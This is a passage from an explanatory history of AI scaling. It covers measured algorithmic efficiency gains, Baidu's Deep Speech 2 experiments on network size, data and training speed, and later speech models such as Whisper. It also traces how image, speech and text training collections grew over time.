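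They attributed the 44-fold gain to batch normalization, residual connections, sparser connections, better-chosen network sizes and automated searches for good designs, but did not measure how much each contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to do so for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training these models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer, they found that most had made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gave 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped.

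They explain most of the remaining difference by scale. The error of a language model, minus the part that no model can remove, falls roughly in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is training compute. If a new method has the same γ as the old one, it saves the same factor at any size. If its γ is larger, the saving grows with compute:

saving ∝ C^(1 − γ_old / γ_new)

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls these two kinds of advance compute-independent and compute-dependent. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, transformers had a larger γ than LSTMs, while Adam and the changes to transformers since 2017 made almost no difference to γ. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 8-fold at a high error and 29-fold at a lower one. When they extrapolated to the compute of large models in 2023, all the methods they considered together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. This includes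 a factor of 352 from the transformer and 3.7 from a better balance between model size and data.

This makes the rate of progress depend on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of dense transformers because the design has not changed.

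Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, equivalent to efficiency doubling every 39 months. Newer data reduced it by a factor of 12. The newest recipe and data together reduced it only about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the two factors.

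| Comparison | Period | Compute saved | Moore's law (24 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown: matching AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 11-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues: language models at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2012–2023 | about 20-fold | 45-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues: language models at 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 45-fold |
| Patel and Han: model recipes alone | 2019–2025 | 3.7-fold | 8-fold |
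| Patel and Han: recipes and data | 2019–2025 | about 15-fold | 8-fold |

For small language models, better methods saved less compute than Moore's law would have supplied. For the largest, they may have saved far more, but that conclusion extrapolates across several orders of magnitude from models of under 30 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the evidence on scale as suggestive but not conclusive. It gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all software progress, including data and the training that follows a model's main run, with an 80 percent range from 2- to 50-fold.

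Measuring these methods by the compute they saved also misses part of their effect. Patel and Han argue that better training recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because gradients explode and memory runs out as models grow. MuonClip, for example, prevents a failure that would not have occurred in a small model.

Developers now test whether a gain persists in larger models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every change to the training recipe on a series of increasingly large models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for an added layer that mixes each token's information with that of its neighbors. At 8 billion parameters, the layer reduced the number of training tokens needed by about 30 percent, with no sign that the benefit declined as models grew.

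### Would the old methods have been enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the algorithms of the 1980s worked well and mainly lacked computing power. Cireşan and colleagues' digit reader supports this view, since it set a record with back-propagation and an S-shaped activation function. Some newer methods also look less essential when older ones are carefully tuned. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which plain gradient descent, with the right settings, came very close to Adam on transformers, although researchers had long thought it much worse. In vision, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) finds that differences between network designs narrow as training grows. However, it measures how closely networks match brain recordings, which may not track their accuracy.

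Other old designs fail no matter how long they train. Ioffe and Szegedy trained Inception with the S-shaped logistic function used in the 1980s, and without batch normalization, a method from 2015, it never did better than guessing. With batch normalization, the same network reached 69.8 percent accuracy, a few points below the version with ReLUs. Hernandez and Brown could not get ShuffleNet, an efficient image network, to learn anything without batch normalization, though they suspect that carefully chosen initial weights would have helped.

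The LSTM is the best test of the counter-view because it trained successfully and only needed more compute. Gundlach and colleagues gave it modern advantages, including plentiful web text and tuned learning rates, and removed dropout, which improved its performance. It still fell further behind the transformer as compute grew. They acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, so the true gap may be smaller.

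If the 352-fold estimate is right, Moore's law would take 17 years to make up the difference. Training compute that grows 5-fold a year would make it up in under four years, if developers could use that compute to train an LSTM. That would be difficult because an LSTM has to process each text one token at a time, which leaves much of a modern chip idle.

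## What did Deep Speech 2 show about scaling size and data together?

Deep Speech 2 combined many advances of the preceding years, including graphics processors, batch normalization and a very large set of recordings. Baidu also measured the effects of network size and data separately. It trained networks with 18 to 100 million parameters, trained another on amounts of speech ranging from 120 to 12,000 hours, and published the word error rate (WER) each time.

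### From sound to text

The hybrid recognizers of the 1990s needed a hidden Markov model, a pronunciation dictionary and a label for every slice of sound. Deep Speech 2 uses one network to turn sound into letters. Its input is a spectrogram, which gives the power of the sound at each frequency in windows of 20 milliseconds. The best version starts with three convolutional layers. They reuse small sets of weights across time and frequency, as the zip-code reader did across an image, and this reuse helps the network handle high and low voices. Next come seven recurrent layers, which process the recording both forward and backward so that each prediction can use the sound before and after it. A fully connected output layer then gives the probability of each character at each time step.

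A transcript lists the letters of a recording but not when the speaker pronounced them. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, gets around this with an extra "blank" symbol. To turn the network's output into text, a program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. With five time steps, the word "cat" can appear as c-c-a-t-blank, as blank-c-a-a-t or in 26 other ways. CTC adds up the probabilities of all these alignments:

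loss = −log Σ (over alignments) Π (over time steps) p(symbol at that step)

Reducing the loss raises the combined probability of all 28 alignments, so nobody has to specify which one is right. A seven-second clip has far too many alignments to list, so the program works through the time steps in order and reuses its partial sums.

The network still makes spelling mistakes, such as "bostin" for "Boston". A separate language model, built by counting word sequences in 250 million lines of web text, helps to correct them. The program searches for the text with the highest score:

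score = log p(text, from the network) + α log p(text, from the language model) + β × number of words

where α and β are weights that the designers tuned on separate recordings. For one nine-layer network, the language model cut the error from 14.93 to 9.52 percent. It held about 850 million word sequences, so the complete system stored many more numbers than the 100 million parameters that published comparisons give for Deep Speech 2.

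### The first Deep Speech

A year earlier, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) had presented a simpler network in *Deep Speech*, with five hidden layers. Only one was recurrent, because recurrent layers make poor use of a graphics processor. They avoided LSTMs for the same reason. Judging by the layer sizes, their largest networks had about 45 million parameters each. For the test on noisy speech, they averaged the outputs of six such networks, with about 270 million parameters in all, and got 19.1 percent of the words wrong, compared with 30.5 percent for the best commercial system they tested.

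The training set contained 7,380 hours of speech, including 5,000 hours that Baidu had recorded. To prepare the network for noisy places, Hannun and colleagues mixed the recordings with background sound from public videos. They combined many short clips because a network could memorize a ten-hour noise track and learn to subtract it. In a comparison on 5,000 hours of speech, the added noise cut the error on noisy recordings from 28.7 to 22.6 percent and barely changed the error on clean ones. The researchers also played loud noise through headphones to some of the people they recorded, because people speak differently in noisy places.

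Hannun and colleagues wrote that their network learned from over 100,000 hours of novel data, but they counted the same 7,380 hours again each time new noise was added.

### Deeper networks at a fixed size

For Deep Speech 2, Amodei and colleagues first varied the number of recurrent layers while keeping every network at 38 million parameters, so deeper networks had narrower layers. They tested simple recurrent units and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs and learn how much of their previous state to keep.

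| Recurrent layers | Simple units | Simple units, batch normalization | GRUs, batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.55% | 14.40% | 10.53% |
| 3 | 11.61% | 10.56% | 8.00% |
| 5 | 10.77% | 9.78% | 7.79% |
| 7 | 10.83% | 9.52% | 8.19% |

Batch normalization made the shallowest network worse but cut the error of the deepest by 12 percent. Without it, going from five recurrent layers to seven brought no improvement. The method worked only when Amodei and colleagues averaged over whole recordings and normalized just the input from the layer below. Normalizing each time step separately did not help.

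Deep Speech 2 also changed the order of the training examples. The CTC loss multiplies together one probability for each time step, so long recordings tend to produce large losses and large gradients, which can destabilize a network early in training, when its weights are still poorly set. A method called SortaGrad therefore presents the recordings from shortest to longest during the first pass and in random order afterward. In the network with seven recurrent layers, SortaGrad cut the error from 11.96 to 10.83 percent without batch normalization but only from 9.78 to 9.52 percent with it, so the two methods evidently solve some of the same problems.

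### More parameters

In the size experiment, Amodei and colleagues widened the layers but kept the number of layers fixed for each type of network. They trained all the networks on the full English data set and tested them on 2,048 recordings of mostly read speech and 2,048 much noisier recordings.

| Parameters | Recurrent units | Error, regular speech | Error, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 million | GRU | 10.59% | 21.38% |
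| 38 million | GRU | 9.06% | 17.07% |
| 70 million | GRU | 8.54% | 15.98% |
| 100 million | GRU | 7.78% | 14.17% |
| 70 million | simple | 8.44% | 15.09% |
| 100 million | simple | 7.73% | 13.06% |

Increasing the GRU network's size 5.6 times, from 18 million to 100 million parameters, cut its errors by 27 percent on regular speech and 34 percent on noisy speech. On regular speech, each doubling in size cut errors by 12 percent on average, but the rate per doubling was 13 percent from 18 to 38 million parameters, 6 percent from 38 to 70 million and 17 percent from 70 to 100 million. There is no sign in these figures that 100 million was close to a useful limit.

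The GRU networks had a clear advantage over the simple recurrent networks at 38 million parameters, but it disappeared at 100 million. A ranking of designs at one size may therefore not hold at another. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of unit, because the simple networks had seven recurrent layers and the GRU networks had three.

On an internal test of 3,300 recordings, Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 13.59 percent, compared with 24.01 percent for its predecessor. This 43 percent reduction combines the effects of more parameters, more layers, convolutions, batch normalization and possibly more data. Amodei and colleagues did not train the old design at the new size, which would have separated some of these effects.

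The results on regular speech make it possible to roughly separate the effect of adding parameters from that of other improvements. A network like the first Deep Speech, with one recurrent layer and 38 million parameters, had an error of 13.55 percent. Better architecture and training cut the error to 8.61 percent with only 35 million parameters. Increasing the parameters to 100 million, along with changing the output symbols and the spacing of time steps, lowered it to 7.73 percent. The total reduction is again 43 percent, and about four fifths of it, on a logarithmic scale, came before the parameter count increased. But this split could depend on the order of the changes. Amodei and colleagues argue that a network with a single recurrent layer cannot exploit thousands of hours of speech, so the added parameters might have helped less without the added depth.

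### Turning long recordings into training data

Public collections, mostly of telephone conversations and audiobooks, supplied 3,340 of the 11,940 hours of English speech. Baidu supplied the rest, including 3,600 hours that came from recordings with unreliable transcripts. These recordings ran from several minutes to more than an hour, too long for the network to process during training.

Baidu's researchers used an existing CTC network to find the most probable alignment between each recording and its transcript. Software then cut the recording wherever the network had produced a long run of blanks, which usually meant silence. The clips averaged seven seconds. The researchers paid people to transcribe several thousand of them and trained a simple classifier to recognize clips that didn't match their transcripts, using clues such as an unusually high CTC loss. Filtering reduced the error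 in the transcripts from 17 to 5 percent and kept more than half of the clips.

An older recognizer thus handled much of the data preparation for a better one. Baidu also assembled 9,400 hours of Mandarin speech, and the same design learned to output Chinese characters directly, with few changes beyond a larger set of output symbols. Researchers no longer had to build a pronunciation dictionary for each language, but they needed thousands of hours of speech.

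### More data, and a questionable power law

For the data experiment, Amodei and colleagues trained one design with 68 million parameters on random samples of the English data. The table also gives the average reduction in error per doubling of the data from the previous row.

| Hours of speech | Error, regular speech | Reduction per doubling | Error, noisy speech | Reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
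| 120 | 29.23% | | 50.97% | |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 20% | 22.99% | 21% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 16% | 20.41% | 11% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 14% | 15.90% | 17% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 11% | 13.59% | 15% |

Amodei and colleagues concluded that error falls as a power law, by about 40 percent for each tenfold increase in data. A power law has the form

error = a × hours^(−b)

and every tenfold increase should then remove the same share of the errors. On regular speech, the first tenfold increase removed 53 percent and the second 39 percent. A power law through the first and last points predicts an error of 15.7 percent at 1,200 hours, well above the measured 13.8 percent. The figure of 40 percent describes the second tenfold increase well and the first poorly.

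A curve that levels off fits the regular speech better:

error ≈ 5.6 + 8.2 × (hours / 1,200)^(−0.46)

A curve that levels off at an error of 5.6 percent passes within 0.1 percentage points of all five results. Extended to 120,000 hours of training data, it gives an error of 6.6 percent. The error would be 5.1 percent if another tenfold increase in data cut it by 40 percent. However, a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit five points fairly easily, so the floor of 5.6 percent is only a guess. The gains on noisy speech rose and fell with no steady decline after 1,200 hours.

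The fixed size of the network is one likely reason for the shrinking gains. A network with 68 million parameters may be large enough for 1,200 hours of data but too small to learn everything useful in 12,000. The 100-million-parameter network, which had a slightly different design, had an error of 7.73 percent with 12,000 hours. Amodei and colleagues compared network sizes using all the data, and compared amounts of data using one network size. They did not test small and large networks on both small and large data sets, as Ellis and Morgan had done in 1999, so their results can't show how fast error would fall if network size and data grew together.

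The first tenfold increase in data may also have been unusually helpful. A network without a pronunciation dictionary has to learn each word's sound and spelling from its recordings, and many words never occur in 120 hours of speech. A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper in 2016, suggested that the lack of a dictionary would make additional data especially valuable.

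Amodei and colleagues suspected that the variety of the speech mattered as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to test this. Random samples of one collection largely share the same kinds of speakers, rooms and microphones, so a larger sample adds less variety than a new source of recordings would. *End-to-End Speech Recognition in English and Mandarin* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2016), a shorter workshop version of the paper, still gives the figure of 40 percent but no longer mentions a power law.

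### Three to five days instead of weeks

These experiments required many training runs, each of which took tens of exaFLOP (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). At about 33 time steps a second, 11,940 hours of speech contain 1.4 billion steps. With 100 million parameters and 20 passes, the usual formula gives

6 × 10⁸ × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 20 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Amodei and colleagues estimated that a training run would take three to six weeks on one graphics processor. They used 8 or 16, which cut the time to three to five days. With 16 processors, their system reached about 50 teraFLOP (50 trillion operations) per second, roughly half of the chips' theoretical peak. At that speed, 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations take about four days.

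The Deep Speech 2 team used data parallelism, in which each processor ran a copy of the network on its own share of the data, typically 64 recordings at a time. Unlike Google's DistBelief, the system was synchronous, so all the copies combined their gradients before making the same update. This made runs repeatable, so an unexplained difference between two runs usually meant there was a programming error. Doubling the number of processors nearly halved the time for one pass through the data. But it also doubled the number of recordings per update, and the team stayed with 8 or 16 processors to get the best final accuracy.

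Adding up the gradients, an operation known as all-reduce, took 13.6 hours per pass through the data on 8 processors with standard software. Baidu's own version cut this to 41 minutes by passing the numbers around a ring of processors and avoiding unnecessary copies through the computer's main memory. This change alone made training 2.5 times as fast for runs on 8 or 16 processors.

Calculating the CTC loss also slowed training, because the system did it on an ordinary processor and had to copy large tables to and from the graphics processors. Moving the calculation to the graphics processors reduced its time from 98 minutes per pass through the data to less than four, and shortened training by 10 to 20 percent. The researchers also wrote their own software for assigning memory. The weights of a 70-million-parameter network took up only 280 megabytes, but the activations for 64 seven-second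 recordings took up 1.5 gigabytes, and an unusually long recording could exceed a graphics processor's memory and stop the run.

Amodei and colleagues reported that their training system was seven times as fast as the one they had used a year earlier. At a doubling every two years, Moore's law would give a 1.4-fold gain in one year and a sevenfold gain in 5.6 years. But much of the speed-up came from removing waste, which a laboratory can do only once, so the comparison is weak evidence about chips. In the abstract of the later conference version, they omitted the sevenfold figure and wrote only that experiments went from taking weeks to taking days.

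The new networks also needed nearly eight times as much computation per example as the first Deep Speech. The faster system therefore let Baidu train them in about the time the old networks would have taken.

### Comparison with human transcribers

Amodei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the same test recordings. Two people transcribed each clip, and the comparison used the better transcript.

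| Test | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 1992 test | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| Wall Street Journal, 1993 test | 4.98% | 8.08% |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 13.25% | 12.69% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55% | 4.85% |
| British and other Commonwealth accents | 13.56% | 8.15% |
| Continental European accents | 17.55% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.44% | 22.15% |
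| Noise-free control recordings | 3.34% | 3.46% |
| Real background noise | 21.79% | 11.84% |
| Artificially added noise | 45.05% | 31.33% |

Deep Speech 2 did better than the workers on four of the eleven tests, all of them clear read speech. It did worse on every accent, though only slightly for Indian speakers, and made almost twice as many errors as the workers in real noise. The Mandarin system did better than people on short voice queries. Its error rate was 3.7 percent on 100 queries, compared with 4.0 percent for five people working together, and 5.7 percent on another 250, compared with 9.7 percent for a single person.

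The human scores were easy to beat. The ICML reviewers objected that earlier studies had found human error rates of 1 to 2 percent on Wall Street Journal sentences, not 5 to 8 percent. They cited *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), which reviews one experiment in which careful listeners got about 1 percent of words wrong and another in which native speakers got 2.6 percent wrong. The experimenters had corrected spelling mistakes in names such as "Fannie Mae", which Lippmann notes can halve the human error rate, and they used different Wall Street Journal sentences from those in the Deep Speech 2 tests. Even so, Deep Speech 2 would probably have lost to careful transcribers on those tests too.

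The reviewers also asked what Baidu had done to keep test material out of its large private training set. One judged that the novelty lay in "scaling up and implementation rather than any methodological advance". The reviewer meant this as a limitation, but it also makes the paper useful evidence here, because Deep Speech 2 combined mostly known methods and showed how much they could improve with more computing and data.

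### From speech to scaling research

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote Deep Speech 2, later moved to OpenAI and now heads Anthropic. He also co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 study of training compute. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, notes that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-wrote the original scaling laws paper in 2020. Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, two other members of the Deep Speech 2 team, contributed to Baidu's 2017 study of learning curves. Shared authorship alone does not establish how much the speech results influenced the later scaling research.

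In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that nobody has yet satisfactorily explained why scaling works, and that its success is "almost entirely an empirical fact". He tentatively suggested that data contain a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. A model would learn the common patterns first, such as the usual order of nouns and verbs, and would need more data and parameters to learn the rarer ones. That would produce steady but diminishing gains, much like those in the data experiment.

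### Speech models since 2015

In 2015 Amodei and colleagues suspected there was "little room" for a general-purpose system to improve on clean read speech. Radford, Kim and colleagues point out in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) that the best error on the clean audiobook test had since fallen from 5.3 to 1.4 percent. The 2015 forecast did not cover the system that reached 1.4 percent, because it was tuned for that audiobook collection. But Whisper, the general-purpose recognizer that Radford and colleagues built at OpenAI, reached 2.5 percent without training on the collection. Some of Whisper's improvement over 5.3 percent comes from more lenient rules about spelling and formatting.

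| System | Year | Parameters in largest network | Hours of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech | 2014 | about 45 million | 7,380 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 100 million | 11,940 |
| Whisper | 2022 | 1.55 billion | 680,000 |
| OWLS | 2025 | 18 billion | up to 360,000 |

From Deep Speech 2 to Whisper, parameters doubled about every 21 months and hours of speech about every 14. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained the largest speech model they knew of, with 18 billion parameters. From Deep Speech 2 to this model, parameters doubled about every 15 months. At the pace of Moore's law, the count would have reached 2.4 billion by then. The hours of speech did not keep rising in the same way, because OWLS used only public recordings.

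Whisper was trained on internet audio that already had transcripts, many of them inaccurate. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) presents this approach, known as weak supervision, as a substitute for careful labeling. Radford and colleagues still had to remove transcripts that other speech recognizers had apparently generated, such as those entirely in capitals or without commas, so that Whisper would not learn to imitate them.

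The result supports the idea that variety matters. Whisper and an older model trained on audiobooks had the same error rate, 2.7 percent, on the clean audiobook test. On other collections, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper made 55 percent fewer errors on average. *OLMoASR* (2025) argues that the composition of a data set is central to how well such a model handles unfamiliar speech, and that research had focused too much on size.

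Radford and colleagues also repeated the data experiment on a larger scale, with a model of 769 million parameters. Increasing the training data from 3,405 to 54,486 hours cut its average error in English from 30.5 to 10.9 percent. Another 12.5-fold increase, to 681,070 hours, cut it only to 9.9 percent. These hours include other languages, so the English portion was smaller. A comparison across languages was more favorable to adding data. The error halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training data, which is equivalent to a 44 percent drop per tenfold increase, close to the 40 percent reported for Deep Speech 2.

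The weak gain in English could mean that Whisper was approaching human accuracy, since professional transcribers did only slightly better on a sample of 25 recordings. The model could also have been too small for its data or not trained for long enough. Its size stayed fixed while the data grew, as in the Deep Speech 2 experiment. Radford and colleagues wrote that they would need scaling laws for speech to decide between these explanations. Chen and colleagues later fitted such laws by varying model size, data and training compute, and found that they could reliably predict a larger model's performance. Larger models helped particularly with languages and dialects that had little training data.

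## How did training data grow?

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, more than 100,000 times as much as the best-known speech collection of 1990 contained. Image and text collections have grown even more since the 1980s, but growth was uneven in all three fields. Training data mostly grew more slowly than Moore's law while people had to label or transcribe every example. It grew faster than Moore's law once developers began to use examples that already included an answer, such as web pictures with captions. In ordinary text, each word can be the answer when a model is trained to predict it from the words before it.

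### Images

The 1989 zip-code reader was trained mostly on digits from envelopes handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. MNIST, the collection used to train LeNet-5, came from forms that census employees and high-school students had filled in for a US government agency. To build such a collection, people had to scan the paper, isolate each digit and label it.

Labeled photographs of everyday objects were also scarce. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a talk on the history of ImageNet, gives the sizes of three standard collections from the 2000s: about 9,000 images in Caltech 101, 30,000 in PASCAL VOC and 37,000 in LabelMe. The web held billions of photographs, but few had reliable labels. Tiny Images, a 2008 collection, contained 80 million small pictures found by typing words into search engines. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) estimated that only 10 to 25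 percent of the pictures for each word were usable.

Deng and colleagues also started from search engines, but they had people check the results. They wanted 500 to 1,000 good images for each of about 80,000 concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Because only about a tenth of search results were right, they gathered more than 10,000 candidates per concept. Li and Deng first considered giving the checking to students and worked out how long it would take for half of the concepts:

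40,000 concepts × 10,000 images × 3 checks / 2 images per second = 600 million seconds

Labeling the images in ImageNet would have taken one person 19 years of nonstop work. Instead, 49,000 people from 167 countries worked on it through Amazon Mechanical Turk between 2007 and 2010. Several people judged each image, and harder categories needed more votes. With two votes in favor and none against, an image labeled "cat" was 97 percent likely to be correct, but one labeled "Burmese cat" was only 83 percent likely to be. In a sample of 80 categories, 99.7 percent of the labels were correct.

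*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet grew from 3.2 million images in 2009 to 14.2 million by August 2014. ImageNet's yearly contest used a subset with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and AlexNet was trained on this subset.

For the next five years most researchers kept using the same 1.2 million images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that models and graphics processors had grown every year while the largest standard training set had not. They blamed a lack of larger collections checked by people. Habit probably played a part too, since researchers mostly used the contest subset even though the full ImageNet was more than ten times as large.

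Sun and colleagues tested the effect of more training data using JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. Software had labeled the images using web page text, links and user behavior, and about 20 percent of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a 101-layer network on ImageNet, JFT-300M or both, then adapted it to find and outline objects in photographs. On a scale of 0 to 100, the network scored 34.3 after ImageNet, 36.7 after JFT-300M and 37.4 after both. As the sample grew from 10 million to 30, 100 and 300 million images, scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points.

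A gain of 2.4 points from 250 times as many images is small. Sun and colleagues thought they had underestimated the benefit because they used settings developed for a million images and had time for only four passes through the data, which took two months on 50 graphics processors. The larger collection also helped larger networks more, adding 3 points to the score of a 152-layer network but less than 2 to that of a 50-layer one. An earlier study had found no further gain at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks had been too small.

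| Collection | Year | Training images | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code digits | 1989 | 9,840 | people |
| MNIST | 1998 | 60,000 | people |
| ImageNet, first version | 2009 | 3.2 million | paid workers online |
| ImageNet contest subset | 2012 | 1.2 million | paid workers online |
| JFT-300M | 2017 | 300 million | software |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5 billion | web captions |
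| WebLI-100B | 2025 | 100 billion | web captions |

Captions removed the need for labels, because a model can learn by working out which caption in a batch belongs to which picture. The largest collections stayed near 10 billion image-caption pairs until *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 100 billion, built at Google DeepMind. With the same training compute, the paper found no significant difference on the usual tests between using this collection and using a 10-billion sample of it. The error on ImageNet fell only from 25.6 to 24.9 percent.

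The extra images helped with things that are rare on the web. On a test of identifying where in the world a household object was photographed, the error fell from 59.1 to 53.7 percent. Results also improved for languages such as Telugu, which accounts for less than 0.04 percent of the web. Filtering the collection for quality, a common way to raise scores on standard tests, removed some of this variety.

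### Speech

Government money paid for most of the early speech collections. DARPA funded TIMIT, in which 630 Americans each read ten sentences. It also supported recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers. For Switchboard, a computer called volunteers, suggested a topic and connected them, so recording was cheap. But people still had to transcribe the calls, which took many times as long as the calls themselves. The Fisher collection of 2004 was larger than Switchboard, partly because its transcribers worked faster and less precisely.

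| Collection or system | Year | Hours | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 1990 | about 5 | read sentences |
| Wall Street Journal | 1994 | about 80 | read newspaper text |
| Switchboard | 1993 | about 300 | telephone calls |
| Fisher | 2004 | about 2,000 | telephone calls |
| LibriSpeech | 2015 | 960 | audiobooks read by volunteers |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 11,940 | the four above except TIMIT, plus Baidu's own |
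| Whisper | 2022 | 680,000 | web audio with transcripts |
| Universal Speech Model | 2023 | 12 million | audio without transcripts |

The training method changed between the last two rows. Whisper learned from recordings that already had transcripts, while Google's Universal Speech Model learned mostly from recordings without them, by predicting hidden parts of a recording from the rest. It needed transcripts only for a much smaller final stage.

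### Text

In the early 1960s, researchers at Brown University had a million words of American English typed onto punched cards. Thirty years later, a million words was still a normal size for a collection. The DARPA-funded Penn Treebank added grammatical labels to about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, and its 930,000-word training portion became a standard test for language models. Epoch AI lists nine notable models from 2015 to 2020 that were trained on that portion. Using a fixed collection let researchers compare methods fairly but gave them little reason to look for more data.

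Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft and wondered whether to design better methods or train an existing one on more text. Their task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". It needs no labeling, because well-edited text already contains the correct word. A program hides the word, guesses it from the surrounding words and checks the answer.

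In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill studied how the amount of training text affects a program's ability to choose between easily confused words. They collected a billion words, a thousand times the largest amount previously used for this problem, and trained four simple learning methods on growing portions of it. Accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the number of words, and no method was close to its limit at a million words, the usual amount. Going from a million words to a billion cut the error on "then" and "than" from 3.8 to 1.2 percent, and on "among" and "between" from 18.2 to 9.8 percent. The error fell by 31 and 19 percent, respectively, for each tenfold increase in text, compared with about 40 percent for Deep Speech 2. The programs also needed more storage as the amount of text grew.

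Banko and Brill suggested that the field should spend more effort on collecting data and less on comparing methods on small collections. In 2002 James Curran and Miles Osborne replied in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* that a billion words were still too few to estimate reliably how often some words occur. For rare words, their result strengthens the case for collecting more text.

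Banko and Brill doubted that many other tasks would offer labels without human annotation. Predicting the next word turned out to be a task that does, and a model that does it well also learns much that is useful for other tasks. Every word in a text becomes a training example, so any readable page can be used for training. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has been copying billions of pages since the late 2000s.

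| Collection or model | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | 1964 | 1 million words |
| Penn Treebank, training portion | 1993 | 930,000 words |
| Banko and Brill | 2001 | 1 billion words |
| Word2Vec, large version | 2013 | 33 billion words |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1 billion words |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 499 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion tokens |
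| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion tokens |

Epoch AI gives an even higher figure, 150 trillion tokens, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of August 2025, but this is probably the number of tokens the model processed in training, including repeats, rather than the number of distinct tokens. The model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, and 6 × 5 billion × 150 trillion is close to Epoch's estimate of its training compute. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day, Epoch gives only 23 trillion.

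### How fast was the growth?

| Data | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: zip-code digits to ImageNet contest | 1989–2012 | 122-fold | 40 months |
| Images: ImageNet contest to WebLI-100B | 2012–2025 | 83,000-fold | 10 months |
| Speech: TIMIT to Deep Speech 2 | 1990–2015 | 2,400-fold | 27 months |
| Speech: Deep Speech 2 to Whisper | 2015–2022 | 57-fold | 14 months |
| Text: Brown Corpus to Banko and Brill | 1964–2001 | 1,000-fold | 45 months |
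| Text: GPT-3 to Qwen3 | 2020–2025 | 72-fold | 10 months |
| Moore's law (1975) | | | 24 months |

The doubling time depends on the endpoints chosen, as it does for pairs of networks. If the first period ends with the 3.2 million images of 2009, the doubling time is 29 months instead of 40. That is still slower than Moore's law, but in the later period training data grew much faster than Moore's law in all three fields.

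Epoch AI currently estimates, from a fit to many language models, that training data sets grow 3.7-fold a year, doubling every 6.4 months. Its previous estimate was 2.4-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 3.0. The largest data sets fit the lower rate better, since they also grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to Qwen3. The average size has probably risen faster than the largest size because models trained on about a million words have dropped out of the list.

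Summaries of this growth can be wrong by a large factor. Epoch AI reported in an older article that data sets grew "by billions of times", from 200,000 words to 1.9 trillion, but that is an increase of 9.5 million times.

### How much text is there?

No data set can keep growing 2.4-fold a year if it consists of text that people have written. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later revised with figures from 2024, estimated when the supply would run out. They began with the number of pages in Google's index:

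250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

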